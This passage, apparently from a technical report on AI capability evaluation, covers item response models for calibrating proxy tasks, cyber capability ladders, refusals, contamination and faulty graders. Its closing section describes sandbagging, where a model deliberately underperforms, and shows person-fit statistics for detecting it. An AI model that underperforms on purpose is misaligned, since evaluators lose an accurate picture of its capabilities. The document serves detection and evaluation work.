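Evaluators should base a ladder's spacing on the largest gain they consider plausible, not on the recent average. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Over a year, task length grows 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. A ladder spaced for the first rate would have given much less warning than its designers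 expected.

### Rungs that trigger safeguards

A ladder is more useful if developers decide in advance what they will do when a model passes each rung. Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds, which they call floors, for all AI companies. Their cyber floors run from assisted multi-step attacks, through unassisted discovery of software flaws, to complete unassisted attacks on hardened targets. At the lowest floor, a model triggers stronger safeguards if its rate of completing The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero. The rule fixes the budget at 100 million tokens and requires evaluators to choose the scaffolding and number of runs beforehand.

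Anterola and colleagues prefer this yes-or-no rule to a threshold such as 5% because no model released before 2026 had completed the attack even once, and any particular percentage would be harder to defend. To avoid a decision that depends on one lucky run, they require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero. But this requirement has no effect, because the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. For one success in ten runs, it is about 0.25%. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would mean at least three successes in ten runs.

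Triggering safeguards after one success is reasonable, since a model can hardly complete a 32-step attack by luck alone. The greater danger is that a model capable of the attack fails every run by chance. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.6 as having a success rate below 5%, but its ten failures only rule out rates above about 26%. Ruling out rates above 5% would take 59 failed runs and cost about $5,000, at roughly $85 per run.

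In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues judged that AI systems had already passed the middle floor for open-source software, citing a project that had found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws. They kept this floor separate from complete attacks because the skills of finding flaws and exploiting them improve at different rates.

Zero Energy is a reasonable test of the top rung, even though it has no defenders. Mythos Preview passed the lowest rung in April 2026, and AISI was publishing results on GPT-6 Astra by late September. If GPT-6 Astra already had the capabilities it later showed on Zero Energy, models went from the lowest rung to the highest in less than six months. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, according to Constantin, so evaluators who wait for a model to pass one rung before building the next may finish too late to give any warning.

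## Fitting an item response model across many systems

The rule for spacing the rungs of a ladder assumed that ability and difficulty can share one scale. An item response model estimates that scale from the response matrix. Evaluators can use it to work out how much easier the proxy is than the stand-in, and how often a capable model would fail the proxy anyway. The simplest version has a serious drawback because it assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model, which is what the evaluators want to check.

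### The one- and two-parameter models

If a model succeeds at a task with probability P, its odds of success are P / (1 − P), so an 80% chance means odds of 4. Suppose these odds equal the model's strength divided by the task's resistance. A model that is twice as strong then has twice the odds on every task. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b,

where θ, the logarithm of strength, is the model's ability and b, the logarithm of resistance, is the task's difficulty. Solving for P gives

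P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)) = σ(θ − b).

This is the one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model. An AI model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 95% if it is three units higher.

In a one-parameter model, every task has the same S-shaped curve, moved left or right. If the proxy has a lower difficulty than the stand-in, every AI model, weak or strong, has a better chance on the proxy. Ge and colleagues' formula for combining AI models with scaffolds is also a one-parameter model, so its good predictions do not show that all AI models share one order of difficulty.

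The two-parameter model gives each task its own discrimination, a:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) traces the two-parameter logistic model to Lord in 1952 and Birnbaum in 1968. A task's difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing, and the curve's slope there is a/4, where a is the task's discrimination. A task with high discrimination separates models whose ability is just below its difficulty from those just above it. On a task with low discrimination, strong models still fail fairly often and weak ones sometimes pass.

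Both versions assume that once a model's ability is known, its result on one task gives no further information about its result on another. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems systematically break this assumption because phrasing, formatting, sampling settings and surrounding context shift their performance non-randomly. A file format shared by the proxy and the stand-in can inflate Loevinger's H, and it also makes the fit count one cause of failure as two.

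### From the response matrix to a scale

For any set of abilities and difficulties, the formula gives each pass in the matrix a probability P and each failure a probability 1 − P. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the cells, and fitting software searches for the abilities and difficulties that make it largest.

An item response model has no unique solution, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. In a two-parameter model, the scale can also be stretched if the slopes shrink to match. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a two-parameter model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, and fixed the scale by setting one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Only differences on the resulting scale are meaningful, so difficulties from two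 separate fits are comparable only if the fits share some models or tasks.

With two tasks, evaluators can fit the one-parameter model by hand. Of the 40 AI models in the earlier two-by-two table, 15 passed only the proxy and one passed only the stand-in. For any single AI model, the chance of passing only the proxy divided by the chance of passing only the stand-in is e^(b_S − b_P), where b_S is the difficulty of the stand-in and b_P is the difficulty of the proxy. This ratio doesn't depend on the AI model's ability, which cancels out. The estimated difficulty gap is therefore ln(15/1), or 2.7 units, with a standard error of √(1/15 + 1/1), or about 1.0. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 4.7 units, so the stand-in is probably harder than the proxy, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

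The rest of the matrix adds information about each model's ability. A model that tried the stand-in but not the proxy adds nothing to the two-by-two table, but in a full fit it still helps estimate the stand-in's difficulty, because its results on other tasks show how strong it is. A full fit can place the proxy and stand-in on one scale even if mostly different models tried them, provided enough tasks or models link the two groups.

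Researchers disagree about how to treat abilities when the data are thin. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, warn that estimating all abilities and difficulties together is fragile, because the data only constrain the difference between ability and difficulty (θ − b), and an error in a model's poorly measured ability passes into the estimated difficulties of the tasks it tried. The usual alternative, marginal maximum likelihood, averages over a range of plausible abilities, normally assuming that they follow a bell curve. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) objects that AI models are few and their abilities may be skewed or clustered, so it estimates abilities and difficulties together.

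The better method depends mostly on the number of tasks. If each model has tried thousands of questions, its ability is well determined and joint estimation does little harm. If each has tried a dozen agent tasks, averaging is safer, but evaluators should check whether a different assumed distribution changes the gap. They should run the same check on priors, the starting assumptions in a Bayesian fit. Paquin and Jain had 1,000 models per question, enough for the data to outweigh the prior. With 12 models, the prior may determine which of two hard tasks is ranked harder.

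Evaluators can also learn more from each model by recording how often it succeeds. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding models with known success probabilities improved difficulty estimates more than adding the same number of models with only pass/fail results, provided the probabilities had little noise.

After estimating the difficulties, evaluators should hold them fixed and estimate only the new model's ability. *Item Response Scaling Laws* separates calibration from testing in this way. The separation also helps when evaluators claim that a model lacks a capability, because the model under test cannot influence the estimated difficulty of the proxy it fails.

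### How certain the order is

Suppose a one-parameter fit estimates the proxy's difficulty at 0.5, with a standard error of 0.4, and the stand-in's at 1.4, with a standard error of 0.7. If n models of known ability each attempt a task once, and each has an even chance of succeeding, the standard error of the task's difficulty estimate is 2/√n. An error of 0.4 therefore corresponds to about 25 such models, and an error of 0.7 to only about eight. This imbalance is typical, because few models are strong enough to have an even chance on a hard stand-in.

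The estimated gap is 0.9. If the two errors are independent, its standard error is √(0.4² + 0.7²), or 0.81, which puts the gap 1.12 standard errors above zero. If every size of gap was equally plausible beforehand, there is about an 87% chance that the proxy is the easier task. To raise this to 95% without improving the proxy's estimate, the evaluators would have to cut the stand-in's standard error from 0.7 to 0.37, which would take about 29 well-placed models instead of eight.

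The errors are rarely independent, because the same models usually provide both estimates. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors raises the chance to 93%, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 82%. Evaluators should take this correlation from the fit. They should also widen the standard errors for related models, as they did for the miss rate.

### Failing an easier task

Even if the proxy is easier than the stand-in, a capable model can fail the proxy. A model with an ability of 1.4 has an even chance of passing the stand-in, and its chance of failing the proxy is 1 − σ(1.4 − 0.5), or 29%. If one failure were enough to claim inability, the claim would be made wrongly for more than a quarter of such models.

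Evaluators can reduce this figure by choosing a much easier proxy. For a 5% chance of failure, the odds of success must be 19 to 1, so the proxy must be ln 19, or about 2.9 units, easier than the stand-in. With the stand-in at 1.4, that puts the proxy at about −1.5. Evaluators can also keep the difficulty the same and use several proxy items, counting the model as having failed only if it fails all of them.

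| Gap between proxy and stand-in | Fails one item | Fails both of two items | Fails all three items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29% | 8% | 2.4% |
| 2.0 | 12% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 2.9 | 5% | 0.3% | below 0.1% |

The last two columns assume that a model's failures on different items are independent given its ability. A model may fail three versions of the same exercise for the same reason, in which case the suite protects little better than a single item.

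Evaluators can also clear fewer models with a suite than with a single item. A weak model with an ability of −1 passes one item of difficulty 0.5 only 18% of the time, but it passes at least one of three such items 45% of the time. When it does, the evaluators can't declare it incapable, even though its chance of passing the stand-in is only 8%.

What the 29% chance of failure means depends on what the fitted randomness represents. If it represents luck that varies from run to run, evaluators can solve the problem by giving each model repeated attempts. But if each model tried each task only once, the 29% could also mean that 29 of 100 equally able models can never do this proxy, and evaluators would need a different item for those models. Evaluators can tell the two cases apart by running each model several times and checking whether its failures are concentrated on certain tasks.

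The 29% is the miss rate for a barely capable model, not for the whole population. Stronger models fail the proxy less often, and a model with an ability of 3 fails it 8% of the time. The gap is also uncertain. If its standard error is 0.81, averaging over the plausible gaps raises the barely capable model's chance of failing from 29% to about 31%.

### Curves that cross

Suppose the proxy has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 0.8, and the stand-in has a difficulty of 1.0 and a discrimination of 2.0. The proxy has the lower difficulty, but the two curves cross, so it is not easier at every ability level.

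| Ability | Chance of passing the proxy | Chance of passing the stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 50% |
| 1.33 | 66% | 66% |
| 2.0 | 77% | 88% |
| 3.0 | 88% | 98% |

The two curves cross where 0.8(θ − 0.5) = 2.0(θ − 1.0), which gives θ = 1.33. Above that ability, the proxy is harder than the stand-in. A model with an ability of 2 completes the stand-in in 88% of its attempts and the proxy in 77%.

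Any two curves with different discriminations cross somewhere. With a_P and a_S for the discriminations of proxy and stand-in, the crossing is at

θ* = b_S + a_P(b_S − b_P) / (a_S − a_P).

If the proxy has lower difficulty and lower discrimination than the stand-in, the second term is positive, so the curves always cross above the stand-in's difficulty. Beyond that crossing, models are more likely to pass the stand-in than the proxy. This reversal affects the miss rate because it occurs among models that can do the stand-in, and the miss rate counts only those models. If the proxy has lower difficulty but higher discrimination, the curves cross below both difficulties, and the reversal affects only models that usually fail both tasks. Evaluators should therefore look for a proxy with high discrimination as well as low difficulty.

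A flat curve often means the proxy requires something unrelated to the ability in question. The photograph of a machine in the earlier example would flatten the curve for this reason.

A one-parameter fit cannot show the crossing, because it gives both tasks the same slope. When every model makes the same number of attempts at every task, the fit ranks tasks by their number of passes, so the order depends on which models the evaluators include. Suppose equal numbers of models have abilities of −1, 0, 1 and 2. They pass the proxy in 50% of attempts and the stand-in in 38%, so the fit ranks the proxy as easier. With equal numbers at 1, 2 and 3, the rates are 75% and 79%, so the fit ranks the stand-in as easier. The standard errors may be small in both cases, because their calculation assumes equal slopes.

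The curves of two benchmarks cross in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places AI models and benchmarks on a common scale and builds on the method of Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists both benchmarks at a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Which benchmark is easier therefore depends on the model. A benchmark's slope partly reflects how widely its questions vary in difficulty, so these figures show that crossing occurs but not how often it occurs between single tasks.

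### Whether the data can support two parameters

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested the assumption of equal discrimination on their eight safety benchmarks. A "correct" answer is one that earns credit on the benchmark, such as refusing a harmful request. They fitted the model with and without this assumption by marginal maximum likelihood, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks. The estimated discriminations varied by a factor of about ten within every benchmark.

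However, the one-parameter model did better on seven of the eight benchmarks under BIC, which penalises every additional parameter. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty, given about 170 AI models and between 200 and 1,300 extra parameters per benchmark. The two results are compatible, because the data can show that questions differ in discrimination without being good enough to estimate each question's discrimination precisely.

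Their split-half check shows how poor the individual estimates can be. They divided the models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on the AdvBench benchmark and 38% on the HarmBench benchmark, so much of the apparent discrimination was due to chance. When the researchers added priors that pulled extreme values towards more typical ones, the figures rose to 68% and 76%.

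A restraint like this is necessary when there are few models. If a task happens to separate the stronger models perfectly from the weaker ones, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. This can easily happen by luck in a panel of a dozen models, and an evaluator who then chose the task as a proxy because of its high discrimination would be relying on that luck.

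These results concern safety behaviour, so the factor of ten may not carry over to tests of capability. But an evaluator still needs evidence to assume equal discrimination for a proxy and a stand-in, and a calibration requires good estimates of only two slopes. Evaluators can improve these estimates by running both tasks repeatedly and by measuring each model's ability separately with tasks of the same kind. If there are too few models even for that, evaluators can group them into weak, middle and strong, as they did for the draft ladder, and check whether the proxy has the higher pass rate in the strong group.

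### Two fits on about a dozen systems

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, use a one-parameter model in a framework for comparing the dangerous capabilities of AI models. They gave 12 commercial models 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Because each question has four options, they set a floor of 25% for guessing:

P = 0.25 + 0.75 σ(θ − b).

They calculated each question's difficulty directly from p, the share of the 12 models that answered it correctly:

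b = ln((1 − p) / (p − 0.25)).

This is the difficulty at which a model of ability zero would have a success rate of p, so the formula treats the whole panel as one average model. Jin and colleagues fixed all the slopes at 1 because 12 models are too few to estimate 3,773 separate slopes. That was reasonable, but it means FUSE cannot detect crossing curves.

With 12 models, p, the share that answer a question correctly, can take only 13 values. If three or fewer models answer correctly, p is at or below the guessing floor and the formula can't give a difficulty, so Jin and colleagues replace p with 0.251. These questions all get a difficulty of 6.6, while a question that four models answer correctly gets 2.1. A fourth correct answer, which might be a guess, therefore lowers the difficulty by 4.5 units. The 3,773 questions have only ten distinct difficulty values.

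This coarseness matters little for comparing models, which is what FUSE is for, because errors average out over thousands of questions. When Jin and colleagues left out one model at a time, the rank order hardly changed. But the difficulties are much too coarse to show which of two hard questions is easier.

The questions are also mostly about the background science needed for a dangerous task, and only 304 of them cover topics specific to a hazard. The ranking of models by accuracy on those 304 correlated at 0.93 with the ranking on the full set. DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced GPT-5.5 at the top, but its lead was well within the statistical error.

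*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fits an item response model to tasks closer to an agent's work. In each of its 250 tasks, an agent must find and repair security flaws planted in real software, without being told what or where they are. Eleven agents attempted each task four times. The researchers fitted a one-parameter model to the number of successes, then refitted it 300 times on resampled data to measure the fit's uncertainty.

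They found that 66 of the 250 tasks had a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, with a 95% interval of 48 to 78. An agent can still solve a task above its ability, but it should succeed in less than half of its attempts. If the task is half a unit above the agent's ability, the fitted chance of success is 38% per attempt, and the chance of at least one success in four attempts is 85%.

The raw results support this reading. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest success rate, failed all four attempts on only 52 tasks, so it must have solved at least 14 of the 66 at least once. The tasks above an agent's ability are the wrong group to count for an inability claim, because one success in several tries counts as a pass.

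The fit also treats the four attempts at each task as independent, which is doubtful. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar overall success rates, 64% and 67%, so the item response model predicts that both would pass some attempts and fail others on about the same number of tasks. But GPT-6 Astra had such mixed results on 44 tasks and Claude on 66. When GPT-6 Astra failed an attempt, it more often failed the other three as well, and a single ability score for each system cannot represent that difference.

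### Tasks that no model passes

CWE-bench has 20 tasks that no agent solved. The item response model has no finite difficulty estimate for such tasks. Suppose ten AI models of ability zero each try a task once and all fail. The likelihood of this result is 28% if the task's difficulty is 2, 83% if it is 4, and 98% if it is 6. The likelihood keeps rising towards 100% as difficulty increases, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. If every model passes, the best-fitting difficulty is negative infinity.

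Software keeps the difficulty estimate finite with a prior or a cut-off, and the reported difficulty then mainly reflects that choice. FUSE's cut-off of 0.251 gives a difficulty of 6.6, but a cut-off of 0.2501 would have given 8.9 from the same model answers.

Tasks that a few models barely pass have a milder form of this problem. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them. Such scores lie on the flat part of the curve, where a large change in difficulty hardly changes the predicted score. Overestimating the difficulty of the stand-in is dangerous in calibration because it makes the proxy look safer than it is.

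Failures provide a lower limit on a task's difficulty. If the strongest model has an ability of 2.0 and fails a task in 59 independent runs, its success rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. With a discrimination of 1, the task's difficulty must then be at least 2.0 + 2.9, or 4.9. Ten failures would put the limit at 3.1. But a task that no model passes gives no information about its discrimination. If the discrimination is actually 2, the 59 failures only show that the difficulty exceeds 3.5.

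Evaluators could use such a limit to show that a task is much harder than the proxy, but they would have to run the task, and they can't do that for most target steps.

### Predicting difficulty from the task itself

If a task is too dangerous or too expensive to run, evaluators might try to predict its difficulty from its description. Ge and colleagues did this for programming tasks. They fitted a one-parameter model to past results, then trained a second model to predict difficulty from features such as the problem statement, the correct solution and the tests. On a benchmark the predictor had never seen, the best version scored 0.70 in one case and 0.74 in another, where guessing would score 0.5. A model fitted to the actual results scored 0.91 in both. Ge and colleagues call such predictions a coarse first estimate.

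Even these scores may overstate how good the predictions are. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, and a predictor can do well just by distinguishing strong agents from weak ones. When Krsteski and Meyer assigned the same difficulty to each of 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks, the score was still 0.715.

They therefore measured how well the predictions ranked tasks within a benchmark. The rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty was 0.40 when the predictor had seen other tasks from the same benchmark and 0.23 when it had not. The best of several statistical methods put only 60% of task pairs from an unseen benchmark in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

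The predictor learns from tasks that at least some systems have tried, so a target step resembles the unseen case or is even harder to predict. If predicted and actual difficulties are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.23 narrows the uncertainty about a task's difficulty by about 3%, which is far too little to support a claim about which of two tasks is harder.

Predictions are more useful early on, for choosing which draft tasks to run, and they can also help evaluators spot odd results. Krsteski and Meyer looked at two programming tasks that OpenAI had audited. One was much harder for agents than predicted, and the audit had found that its instructions left out necessary information. The other was easier than predicted, and OpenAI had cited it as an example of a task that models had probably seen in training. Two cases are weak evidence, but a large gap between prediction and result is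 a reason to inspect a task before using it as a proxy.

### More than one ability

All of these fits represent each model's ability as a single number, and there is respectable evidence for that simplification. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Hardy and colleagues suggest this is because language models all learn by predicting internet text, and this shared training may dominate their performance on every task.

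Yet 75% still allows many exceptions. If a common factor explains 75% of the variance in both a proxy and a target step, and they share nothing else, their scores correlate at 0.75. If half of all models pass the proxy and one in five can carry out the target step, as in the earlier calculation, the miss rate is about 8%. The 75% figure also describes averages over whole benchmarks, in which the peculiarities of single tasks largely cancel out.

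More detailed data point to several abilities rather than one. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that one factor explained 47% of the differences between models and three explained 77%. Adding a second dimension greatly improved predictions of held-out models' answers, and adding a third improved them less. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) also rejected a single factor, within HarmBench alone. Both results are about safety behaviour, where several dimensions are easy to explain. A model that refuses more harmful requests tends to refuse more harmless ones too, so its score rises on one benchmark and falls on another.

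For capabilities, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) compared a single-ability, two-parameter model with a model that has several abilities. The two predicted scores about equally well when calibrated on 16 questions, but with 128 questions the model with several abilities had a smaller error on every task. When a single scale predicts well on a small data set, it may therefore only be because there is too little data to reveal other abilities. The questions were mostly short with clear answers, and long agent tasks may draw on abilities they didn't test.

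In security work, the strongest agents have clearly different profiles. CWE-bench divides its tasks into ten classes of weakness, and each of the four leading agents comes first in at least one class. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude never did. Each class has only 17 to 40 tasks, so some of the changes in the lead must be due to chance. FUSE has larger samples and still finds big differences within models. Eight of its 12 models had a higher estimated ability in biology than in chemistry, by up to 2.0 units. The largest difference is more than twice the 0.9-unit gap in the worked example. For a model with a difference that large, a chemistry proxy could easily be harder than a biology proxy that looks more difficult on a common scale.

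Researchers outside Epoch have extended its index to four abilities, which they interpret as abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long agent tasks and older question-answering tests. The extension predicted held-out scores better than a single scale did. But results were available for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated fits produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that a developer's new releases tend to improve on its old ones. An evaluator with 20 models and a handful of tasks cannot estimate four abilities, and would do better to measure ability on tasks of the same kind as the stand-in and leave out general benchmarks.

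Adding abilities does not by itself capture what an inability claim needs. In the usual model with two abilities, the chance of success is

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d),

where d sets the difficulty. A high enough value of θ₂ makes up for any weakness in θ₁, so no skill is ever strictly necessary. The argument from a failed proxy says the opposite, that a model without the skill cannot carry out the target step at all.

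Jo and Wilson describe another family of models from educational testing that fits this argument better. Each system either has or lacks each skill, and each task requires certain skills. A system with all the required skills passes except for an occasional slip, and any other system passes only by a lucky guess. If the proxy requires one skill and the stand-in requires that skill and others, a system with all the stand-in's skills fails the proxy only when it slips. If no system passes the stand-in by guessing and each system attempts the proxy once, the miss rate equals the proxy's slip rate, so a proxy with a 4% slip rate would miss 4% of capable systems.

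To use such a model, evaluators must first specify which skills each task requires, and they may not foresee every way to complete a task. The model is also hard to fit. When the researchers who extended Epoch's index tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, the fit did not converge. For now, counting the capable models that fail the proxy is a more dependable test of necessity than any fitted curve.

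## Telling inability from refusal, deliberate underperformance and faulty tasks

A failure in the response matrix may mean that the model lacked the skill, refused, ran out of tokens, or gave a correct answer that the grader rejected. Treating the last three as inability introduces an error whose direction depends on the task and model affected.

| What happens | Effect on the calibration | Effect on the inability claim |
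|---|---|---|
| Capable models in the population fail the stand-in | The stand-in looks too hard, and these models drop out of the miss rate | Often too confident |
| Capable models in the population fail the proxy for an unrelated reason | The proxy looks too hard, and false order violations appear | Too cautious |
| Models in the population have practised the proxy | The proxy looks too easy, and order violations disappear | Too confident |
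| The model under test fails the proxy for an unrelated reason | None | Possibly false |

In the earlier example of 40 models, the miss rate was 1 in 10. Suppose four more models could do the stand-in but refused to try it, and three of them failed the proxy. The true miss rate would then be 4 in 14, or 29%.

### Refusals and models that give up

Evaluators can find most refusals by reading transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which had tried 71 capture-the-flag exercises ten times. One model refused in about 30% of its attempts, usually by submitting an apology as its answer. AISI could not tell whether the model was able to solve the tasks it had refused.

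Other models gave up without refusing. They started a task, then declared it impossible or asked the user for help. On ten unsolved tasks, three of the models made such statements in 20% to 60% of their messages. A search for apologies would miss these statements, but a low rate of tool use is an easily measured warning sign. All three models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the instructions told them to use one every time.

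The first remedy is to run the refused task again. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of its cyber tasks, AISI got past the refusals with a small number of repeat attempts. Each rerun should replace a refused attempt, so that every model gets the same number of real tries. If a model still refuses and no helpful-only version exists, evaluators should leave the cell blank and report a range for the miss rate. In the example, the range runs from 9% (1/11), if the only capable model among the four is the one that passes the proxy, to 31% (4/13), if only the three that fail the proxy are capable.

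### Weak elicitation

To check whether a token budget was large enough, evaluators can look at how fast the success rate was still rising when the tokens ran out. McFadyen and colleagues calculate

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2,

which is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens at the current pace. They treat less than one percentage point as a sign that the curve is flattening. If a model goes from 40% at 25 million tokens to 43% at 50 million, g is about 10 points, so the budget was too small. Evaluators don't need separate runs at the lower limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends applying it afterwards to runs that have already finished, so that both scores come from the same attempts.

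McFadyen and colleagues found that fixed budgets can understate the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones. Weak elicitation is therefore particularly harmful to a calibration, because the newest models are usually the ones that can do the stand-in.

A model that runs out of tokens on a task might still have failed with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which one model hit the token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. Even when more tokens don't help, the model may not be incapable of the task, because another kind of help might work. On a set of medical questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that larger budgets added only 0.3 points to the average score, but letting models submit repeatedly raised the share of attempts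 that reached a fixed quality mark by 14 percentage points.

### Practice on a published proxy

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, show how much practice can affect scores. They compared a mathematics model with versions that other researchers had trained further on reasoning tasks, which scored 27 points higher on average. They then gave every model the same practice. Each model got one question with its answer, then trained on the test questions without answers, earning a reward when it agreed with its own most common answer. After that, the average gap almost vanished, although a version trained on a stronger model's output kept a lead.

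For an inability claim, it hardly matters whether such training teaches the skill or reveals it. If brief practice is enough for a model to pass, an attacker who can train the model could provide that practice, so the original failure was poor evidence that the harmful step was out of reach.

Some models have also seen the proxy's questions in training. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) tests for this by comparing a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on reworded ones. It then subtracts the same difference for a clean model, because rewording can change the difficulty. On one benchmark, rewording lowered even clean models' accuracy by about 21 points. Models deliberately trained on leaked questions had an average advantage of 18.7 points on the original wording, while models trained only on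 legitimate material had none. The method missed models trained on the reworded questions themselves, but newly written questions detected them.

Among 47 public models, the ranking on original questions correlated at 0.997 with the ranking on reworded ones. This supports using leaderboards to compare models. It is less reassuring for calibration, which compares tasks, because if every model has practised the proxy equally, the proxy looks easier relative to the stand-in while the ranking of models stays the same.

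The earlier proxy has a difficulty of 0.5, and the stand-in has a difficulty of 1.4. If practice made the proxy 1.2 units easier for the models, its difficulty for an unpractised model is 1.7, which is harder than the stand-in. An unpractised model with an ability of 1.4 would then fail the proxy 57% of the time, not the 29% implied by a difficulty of 0.5.

Evaluators can check for memorisation by testing models on fresh variants of the proxy, but the variants must be equally difficult. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) automatically rewrote 16 security exercises while preserving the method of solution. When they renamed the variables and added comments, the average score was still 96%. When they used a tool that encrypted the text in the program and compressed the code, it fell to 28%. Models had to do extra work to read the disguised programs, so the lower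 score isn't evidence that they had memorised the originals.

### Broken graders and missing resources

Faulty tasks can create a false ceiling, a level that no model seems able to exceed. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 programming tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions. Such faults are common. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined ten benchmarks and found that seven had flawed tasks and seven had flawed grading.

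If every attempt by every model fails, evaluators should suspect the task first, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises. They can run a known correct solution through the same environment and grader, and if that solution fails, the task is broken.

Checking a task with a known solution won't reveal a fault that affects only some models. In many agent tests, grading starts when the agent takes a specific action, such as calling a tool that ends the session. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) warns that an agent program that ends sessions differently may never trigger the grader, and that benchmarks usually store a missing grade as a failure. A new model could therefore fail a proxy that worked throughout calibration, so evaluators should record "no grade" separately from "fail".

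AI systems can help with reading transcripts, but people still have to check the results. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built scanners for tool failures, unclear answer formats, leaked answers and tasks that models can solve by guessing. They confirmed several faults, including a grader that rejected "light blue" because the answer key had "blue". On tool failures, one scanner caught 74% of the cases people had confirmed, but another caught only 17%. Scanners also can't detect a grading error that leaves no trace in the transcript.

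If a fault affects a share r of the transcripts and a reader notices it with probability s, then n transcripts without a detected fault rule out r at the usual 5% level when

(1 − rs)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

To rule out a fault that affects 5% of transcripts, a person who notices 80% of faults must read about 75 transcripts, and a scanner that detects half must check about 120. The sample should come from the proxy and the stand-in, because a sample from a whole benchmark could easily miss a fault in one task.

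Results from many models can also point to a wrong answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for questions that stronger models were more likely to get "wrong". A panel of strong models judged that 95% of the 200 questions the method ranked as most suspicious had wrong keys. The method suits questions with a definite wrong alternative. It is little help with a hard agent task that every model fails, since strong and weak models all get the same result.

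### Person-fit statistics

A model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Its transcripts may look like honest attempts, but its pattern of results can give it away. A person-fit statistic measures how well one test-taker's passes and failures match the pattern that an item response model predicts. The most common one, l_z, takes five steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of the tasks from other models' results, and the suspect model's ability from its own.
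2. For each task i, calculate P_i, the chance that a model of this ability passes.
3. Give the task a weight w_i = ln(P_i / (1 − P_i)). The weight is positive if the model should usually pass and negative if it should usually fail.
4. Add up (X_i − P_i)w_i over all the tasks, where X_i is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
5. Divide the total by √(Σ w_i² P_i(1 − P_i)), its standard deviation.

Failing an easy task and passing a hard one both lower the total. In the next table, two invented models each pass three of six tasks, so a one-parameter fit gives them the same ability estimate. Model A passes the three easiest tasks, while Model B fails the easiest and passes the hardest.

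| Task | Chance of passing | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3 | Pass: +0.14 | Fail: −2.86 |
| 2 | 88% | 2 | Pass: +0.24 | Pass: +0.24 |
| 3 | 73% | 1 | Pass: +0.27 | Pass: +0.27 |
| 4 | 27% | −1 | Fail: +0.27 | Fail: +0.27 |
| 5 | 12% | −2 | Fail: +0.24 | Fail: +0.24 |
| 6 | 5% | −3 | Fail: +0.14 | Pass: −2.86 |
| **Total** | | | **+1.30** | **−4.70** |

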